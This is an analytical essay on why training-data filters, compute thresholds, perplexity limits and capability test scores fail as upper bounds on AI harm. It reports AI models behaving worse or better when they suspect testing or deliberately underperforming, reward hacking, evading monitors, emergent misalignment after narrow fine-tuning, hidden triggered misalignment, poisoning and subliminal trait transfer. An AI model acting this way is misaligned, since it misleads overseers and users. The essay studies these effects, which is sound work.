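Filtering training data can leave a model with much less precise knowledge of a subject, while taking little computing and doing little measured damage to the model's other abilities. Its effect also lasts longer than that of most alternatives. Marosi and Antal found that chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

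A company that runs its own model can add other controls that become impossible once the parameters are public. It can refuse to fine-tune the model on hazardous text and can check what users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could also keep the material left out of the training data in a separate library and open it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

The benefit of filtering training data seems to be limited to knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, some of their models became easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to insult people from almost any text because insults require no precise facts. Rathi and Radford did not see this problem with medicine. When trained to refuse medical questions, their models with medical words filtered from the training data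 refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model.

### Training data against the five conditions

If a fact that nobody could infer, such as a random password, is missing from the training data, the model can only guess it. Most skills do not depend on directly relevant data in this way, because documents about other subjects can teach part of the skill, as the chess models show.

The information available to a model can grow even if the developer never adds another document, because the model can derive new facts from old ones and users can supply more in their prompts. Keeping the parameters private prevents unauthorized fine-tuning, but it does not prevent the model from gaining information in these ways.

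A complete inventory would have to include every passage that teaches the subject, even in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

Marosi and Antal give a formula for the effect of such leaks. Suppose that a filter leaves a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill in the data. Then, for models with the same general ability,

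odds of success = *f* × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none).

If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time with all the examples, its odds are 9. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time with none, its odds are 0.11. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples gives odds of

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 1,

which is a success rate of 50 percent. Even a filter that misses only one example in a hundred leaves a success rate of about 17 percent. The formula closely matched the results for chess and for questions about capital cities, but other skills needed an additional factor fitted to the data.

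Hazardous content in training data is hard to measure because developers have to rely on classifiers to judge trillions of tokens. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was a large language model following written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of the hazardous subject than one trained without any filter. Outsiders have even less information. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the O'Brien study, the companies that reported filtering for safety had not disclosed their methods or how much data they removed.

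The harm that a given amount of text can make possible has no known upper limit. A page that is useless to a weak model may give a stronger one enough to work out what is missing. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behavior on other subjects, and a model can combine skills that no single document combines, so nobody can determine the maximum harm by reading the documents one at a time.

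## Training compute and capability scores as limits

The harm that a text makes possible depends on the model that learns from it, so it makes sense to look for a limit on the model itself. A model's parameters contain everything it has learned, but nobody can read its abilities from them the way an inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building. Regulators and developers therefore rely on substitutes. Regulators count training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model, and developers test the finished model and score the results.

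### Thresholds in law

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data, the training compute is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

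This is just under the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 on data Anthropic released about its model training.

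These laws work much like DOE's hazard categories. They sort models by a quantity that people can know in advance, and impose stricter duties as it increases. But DOE derived its thresholds from a radiation dose, whereas nobody has derived the threshold of 10²⁵ operations from a particular harm. A gram of plutonium also remains equally hazardous from year to year, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

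Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate compute before training begins and count it with little effort, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They recommend using a threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, but not to decide what safeguards those models need. Ansari adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they draw so much power, and that governments can restrict access to the chips.

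Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A compute threshold used as a filter can tolerate some uncertainty, because a regulator can examine a few harmless models above the threshold and add a few dangerous ones below it by other means, but a threshold used as a worst-case bound fails if even one model below it is dangerous.

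According to Ansari, governments rely on training compute figures that developers report and have no independent way to check them. The figures can also leave out compute that contributed to a model's capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model's own training may stay far below the threshold even though much of its skill came from a model above the threshold. Training compute then fails the closure condition, because the small model gains capability from outside without adding to its count.

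### Two years of a fixed threshold

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀/6^*t*.

Suppose that a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous skill. Two years later, the same skill takes

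10²⁶/36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a third of even the European threshold. A developer who stays just under 10²⁶ can by then train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the law passed. To keep covering the same skill, the legislature would have to halve its threshold about every four and a half months.

The sixfold figure is an average with a lot of uncertainty. If efficiency only tripled each year, the skill would still take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Many improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses. In the paper's invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone with little compute may therefore gain less than the average from new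 algorithms. This gives little reassurance near the legal thresholds, where the training runs are large.

Anthropic supplied direct evidence of the erosion in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A commenter replied that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶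 operations, though he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a compute threshold alone had already failed to cover one incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible. But if progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of it.

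Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ rather than lower it. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Raising it would keep the law focused on the largest models of the day. But a dangerous skill remains dangerous when better models appear, so the only thing that matters for a worst-case bound is continuing to cover the same capabilities, which lowering the threshold would do.

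More accurate counts of training compute would not make it a reliable limit on capability, because training keeps getting more efficient. Chips that meter their own operations would make reported figures harder to falsify, but Ansari quotes an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year over the shortest combined period, five and a half years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 19,000 before the chips were common.

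### Harm from small models

Some harms do not require a large training run. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation networks, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning scams and similar campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take at most 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the European threshold.

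Puri started from real cases, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He divided each into steps that generate text, images or sound, ran those steps on an older data-center chip called the V100, and recorded the processing speed and memory speed they needed. He varied uncertain details, such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image, to get a range of requirements for each campaign. Ten V100s, which sell secondhand for a few thousand dollars in total, exceeded the highest requirement for every campaign.

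The simulation shows that the computing power is affordable, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that small models are good enough, but he cites experiments in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in which listeners identified synthetic speech only about 60 percent of the time. Small models are also improving. Among more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to average 35 percent on a set of six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Because the Brexit campaign took place years before modern language models, training compute fails the necessity condition for this kind of harm.

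A regulator might respond by lowering the threshold until it covers such campaigns. For comparison, Puri measured several ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems. Each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop these ordinary uses too. EPA avoids the equivalent problem by setting separate limits for phosgene and propane, but a computing operation is the same whether it is used to predict a protein's structure or to fake a voice.

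### What perplexity measures

If compute is a poor guide to what a model has learned, a regulator could measure the learning more directly. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text that it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

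Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss. Take a text of three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39,

and the perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero.

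Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they take one, two and three bits to store, so the whole text takes six. To predict well, a model has to learn spelling, facts, the rules of programming languages and much else. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a test text, therefore reflects everything the model has learned that helps with that text, without anyone having to list it.

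### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and argued for perplexity as a measure developers could share. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the models' average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1.

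Most of the fall in loss was recent. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss on it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Toby Ord suspected that the bend in the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it had little test text.

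Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

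Perplexity has advantages over benchmark scores as a limit. It keeps falling as models improve, whereas benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An engineer who knows the pressure in a vessel can calculate how far people should stand from it, but nobody can calculate what a model at 0.70 could do. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November 2026, and at the recent rate it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

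Comparing developers' models is also difficult, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, its perplexity per token is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

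### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the most basic of which is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

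In 2023, Davidson and other researchers argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that tools, better prompts and fine-tuning could greatly improve a finished model at little cost. Kaplan's figures show how large such gains have since become. They use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports.

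| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the losses in that column are comparable only between models from the same company. The OpenAI rows alone support Kaplan's point, because a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

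OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster at the start of 2026, but capability scores did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes METR researchers' hypothesis to explain this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and capability scores reflect this while perplexity does not. The hypothesis fits OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A model that needs a million tokens of reasoning to solve a problem might have the same loss as one that could never solve it.

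Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining, or add a second training objective, to make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. This would cost almost nothing, since customers do not pay for low loss. A developer could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

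Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed scoring rule can teach a model to raise its score without doing the intended task. Kaplan compared four models that were post-trained at about the same time. In automated audits, where a higher score means more misaligned behavior, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the others 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order of increasing strength. This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining makes a model safer, because there were only four models and Kaplan concedes that the one with the best result was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

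One argument for OpenAI's side is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research it does without people. Most of this plan depends on tests of finished models.

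### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure of capability expresses test results in human working time. Its researchers give an agent many tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and record how long the people took. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to that time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A simple curve of this kind is

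*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success declines. With *h* at 4 hours and *b* at 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. On tasks that would take a person a 40-hour week, it still succeeds one time in eleven. The time horizon is therefore a point on a slope, and an engineer who treated it as the longest task an agent can do would be badly wrong.

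The measure is also limited by its supply of tasks. Once an agent completes nearly every task in the collection, its horizon depends on a handful of failures, and new tasks that take people weeks are expensive to prepare. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

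Some analysts have estimated newer horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data published by OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. For someone setting an upper limit, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. But an attack on a computer network may resemble a tidy benchmark more than office work does, in which case the shorter horizon would be misleading.

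### Arguments from inability

Many developers have published safety frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction. The frameworks treat such a capability as an intolerable risk unless there are sufficient safeguards. If tests show that the model lacks it, the developer can make an inability argument in its safety case:

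1. To cause the harm, someone would have to complete certain steps.
2. The tests are no harder than those steps.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. The testers brought out everything the model could do.

If all four statements are true, the model cannot cause the harm. As with Haddon's first strategy, the developer then does not have to show that any safeguard works.

The tests can be quite realistic. In one design the Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the groups' success rates. But the testers have to know the steps. A model might help someone find an easier route that the simulation leaves out, so the list of steps can be incomplete, just as a list of possible failures can.

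A run of failures does not rule out occasional success. A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time has an almost 5 percent chance of failing 100 independent tries in a row, yet if 10,000 people each tried once with it, about 300 would succeed. A test that takes novices several weeks is hard to repeat often enough to rule out a success rate this low.

### Why a test score is a lower limit

The fourth statement in the argument is usually the hardest to defend. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability, and its results depend on the testers' skill and budget. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. The high forecasts allow for better prompts, tools and software around the model. Results also depend on inference compute, as AISI's hacking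 tests showed.

A test score is only a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that passes a test honestly has the capability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used a poor prompt. The people who later use the model far outnumber the testers, have months instead of days, and can use methods invented after the tests. If the parameters are public or stolen, they can also fine-tune the model for a single purpose.

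Unlike the mass of plutonium, a model's test results can change if the model suspects it is being tested, which adds another source of error. The model may behave better than usual, which would hide harmful tendencies, or deliberately do badly, which would hide a capability. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of evaluations as loss falls, so the error could grow along with the capability that testers are trying to measure.

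Testers can fine-tune the model to do as well as possible on tasks similar to those in the test, which makes it harder for the model to deliberately underperform. This works best for skills with many good examples and an automatic way of scoring them, such as programming. It is less convincing for long, unusual plans, because testers may have no successful examples to train on.

### The size of a safety margin

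The usual remedy is a safety margin. A developer that considers a certain score dangerous stops, or adds safeguards, at a lower score. The margin has to cover the error in the measurement, the progress that models make before the next test, and the capability that testers failed to bring out:

margin = measurement error + progress between tests + elicitation gap.

Suppose that a developer considers a score of 200 on the capability index dangerous and tests its models every three months. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154.0, with an upper confidence limit of 158.4, so 4.4 points is a reasonable allowance for measurement error. Anthropic's best unreleased model rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points. For the elicitation gap, the developer could use the difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same pretraining loss. This is also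 10.5 points. The margin is then

4.4 + 10.5 + 10.5 = 25.4 points,

and the developer has to stop at about 175.

The developer could just as well use the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which is 22 points at almost the same loss. The margin would then grow to 36.9 points and the stopping point would fall to about 163, below the score of a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. A criminal group could hardly repeat the major research effort that OpenAI put into o3. This is a fair objection to using o3 when the concern is misuse by a small group, but not when it is theft by a government. The choice between the two examples moves the stopping point by more than three months of progress, and no principle determines which is right.

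Past rates of progress are not a safe basis for setting a margin between tests either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. A margin based on the earlier rate would have covered only about half of the progress between tests after that date.

Engineers also choose safety margins partly by convention, but they can often base them on tests that push a part until it breaks or on physical maximums, such as the reaction rate that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed for nitrogen. A developer setting a margin for better elicitation has only a list of past gains, and a new way of prompting or training the model could soon produce a larger one.

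## Why generalization defeats limits set on inputs

A kilogram of propane releases about 46,000 kJ when it burns, whether it is the first kilogram in the tank or the thousandth. Because that figure is fixed, an engineer can turn a weight into an upper limit on harm. Tokens, training examples and operations have no such figure, for a reason that applies to all of them:

1. An analyst who wants to limit harm by counting something needs to know the most that each unit can contribute.
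2. A model that generalizes can use one unit of input in many new behaviors, and how many depends on what else the model has learned.
3. So nobody knows the most that a unit can contribute, and an exact count of the inputs does not limit the behaviors.

This argument does not show that models are dangerous, since most new behaviors are harmless. It also does not apply to limits on what a system's outputs can affect, such as the spending cap on a payment card. A strict maximum does exist, because a model has a finite number of parameters and writes a finite number of tokens, but like the 680-megaton limit for Castle Bravo, it is far too large to be useful. The second step of the argument is the one open to dispute, because it depends on how well models generalize.

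### Combinations of skills

Suppose that language draws on 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or following an "if–then" argument, and that a task needs five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996)/(5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8 × 10¹².

One 100-token example of each set would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total, roughly 55 times the size of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. A model that can handle most of these sets must therefore combine skills in ways that were absent from its training data.

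By the same arithmetic, the effect of a piece of training text depends on how many skills the model already knows. The same text, teaching one new skill, could add 210 new sets of five skills to a model that knows ten, or about 41 billion to a model that knows 1,000.

These figures count possible combinations, which a model may or may not be able to carry out. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect larger models to manage many of them. In the theory, each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and a model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. The theory relies on the experimental finding that a tenfold increase in parameters and data roughly halves a model's avoidable prediction error, the part not caused by the unpredictability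 of language itself.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts. If we join the texts in pairs, at most 20 percent of the pairs contain a mistake. A model ten times as large makes mistakes on 5 percent of texts, and so on at most 10 percent of pairs. Its guarantee for pairs of skills is then as good as the smaller model's guarantee for single skills. Another tenfold increase halves the error rate again and extends the same guarantee to sets of four. With 1,000 skills, the guarantee then covers 41 billion sets of four, where the smallest model's covered 1,000 single skills.

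The theory assumes that texts mix skills at random and that the questions closely track prediction error. Arora and Goyal also note that their definition of competence covers only texts of the same kind as the training data.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea on chatbots. They picked a few skills at random from a list of 101 and asked for a short text on a given topic that illustrated all of them. One prompt asked for three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, earned full marks on 36 percent of the questions with five skills and 29 percent of those with six. A stricter version left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.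 GPT-4's figures there were 12 and 8 percent. Most other models already struggled with three skills.

Yu and colleagues then used the frequency of the rarer skills and topics in a large public dataset to estimate that at most 7 percent of the five-skill combinations would appear in GPT-4's training text. Even if GPT-4 had succeeded on every one of those, at least 5 percentage points of its 12 percent success rate came from new combinations. For six skills the share was 0.1 percent, so nearly all the successes came from new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, although people checked a sample.

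Later experiments showed that a model can get better at combining skills with little training. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on about 14,000 short texts that each illustrated one to three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers tested the model on combinations of 48 other skills, such as logic and common sense. It earned full marks 37 percent of the time with three skills, up from 4 percent, and 9 percent of the time with four, up from 1 percent, although no training text had combined four skills. Those 48 skills can form 17,296 sets of three, which is more than the number of training texts.

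Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three operations, then tested them on unfamiliar chains of up to eight. Models that had only imitated worked examples soon failed as the chains grew longer, while models trained with reinforcement learning were about 40 points more accurate on average.

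### What learning theory can guarantee

Statistical learning theory does prove upper limits for models, but they are limits on average error. One family of such limits is called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a close relative that applies to a single trained model *h*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

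*R*(*h*) ≤ *R*train(*h*) + Δ × √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*m*)].

- *R*(*h*) is the model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data.
- *R*train(*h*) is its average error on *m* training examples, drawn independently.
- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible error on one example.
- *P*(*h*) is the weight that the analyst gave the model before seeing the data. Simpler models get more weight. If software can compress the model to *C* bits, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is about 0.69 × *C*.
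- δ is the chance that the bound is wrong.

(The full PAC-Bayes version covers a model drawn at random from a range of models, and replaces ln(1/*P*(*h*)) with a measure of how far that range departs from the analyst's starting weights.)

Suppose that a model compresses to 100,000 bits, gets 10 percent of a million training examples wrong, and that the analyst accepts a 1 percent chance of being mistaken. The error on each example is 0 or 1, so Δ is 1, and the second term is

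√[(69,300 + 4.6)/2,000,000] ≈ 0.19.

The model's average error on new examples is then at most 29 percent. If the model needed 10 million bits, the second term would be 1.86 and the bound would be far above 100 percent. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

For years such bounds were vacuous for language models because the models have so many parameters. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones by training models in a highly compressed form. For a model with 124 million parameters, they proved an average loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The bound for the ordinary version was 70.76. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

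*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended the bounds to models that people use by counting tokens instead of documents, which makes *m* much larger. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the bound shows that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time; for the 70-billion version, the limit is 58.3 percent. By the formula above, at 2 bits per parameter and 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty for size is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, which accounts for the larger model's weaker bound. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) later derived bounds that tighten as models grow, provided that the data grows in proportion.

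These theorems are evidence that models learn more than their training examples, but they do not limit the worst thing a model could do in a new situation. An agent with a proven average error rate below one in a million could still make 1,000 errors in a billion actions, and a misspelled word and an emptied bank account would each count as one error. If an analyst measured harm instead of errors, Δ would be the greatest harm that one action can do, which the analyst would need to know beforehand.

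The bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues limit their guarantee further, to new continuations of passages in the dataset and not to "data with contexts that are different". Someone who writes a prompt to make a model misbehave does not draw it at random from the training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the theory to models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers, but the guarantee still covers the average reward over a fixed distribution of prompts.

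### Narrow training that changes broad behavior

Some of the strongest evidence that inputs have no fixed effect comes from fine-tuning on narrow subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Counting the insecure programs would not have distinguished the harmful training set from the educational one.

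*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, so a reviewer who removed only the absurd examples would have left the more harmful ones. Reinforcement learning also caused the effect, although it gave the model only a score for each answer and no bad examples to copy.

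The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six smaller models became clearly misaligned, at 18 percent, because the training also included ordinary chat. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results can depend on features as minor as the length of the training answers.

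Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal calculations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the advice as code, or the code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal calculations before fine-tuning could help predict its behavior afterward.

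If this work holds up, developers could use it to decide which prompts to test. But the correlation overstates how well the method predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer. A correlation also only ranks prompts by risk. An upper limit would require a distance beyond which the model never misbehaves, and nobody has found one.

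It is also hard to confirm that the problem has gone. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which examined models given harmless data during or after the harmful training, reports that common remedies can hide the behavior until something in the context triggers it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 fine-tuned models and found that models scoring zero on the usual eight test questions can still show changes in deception or discrimination.

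*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poisoned data's effect. Just as losing heat can cause frostbite, reducing the share of poisoned data can increase the harm, which makes this the most awkward result for anyone who wants to limit the amount of bad data.

### Traits passed on through numbers

An inspector may find nothing objectionable in training data and still miss what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except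 numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

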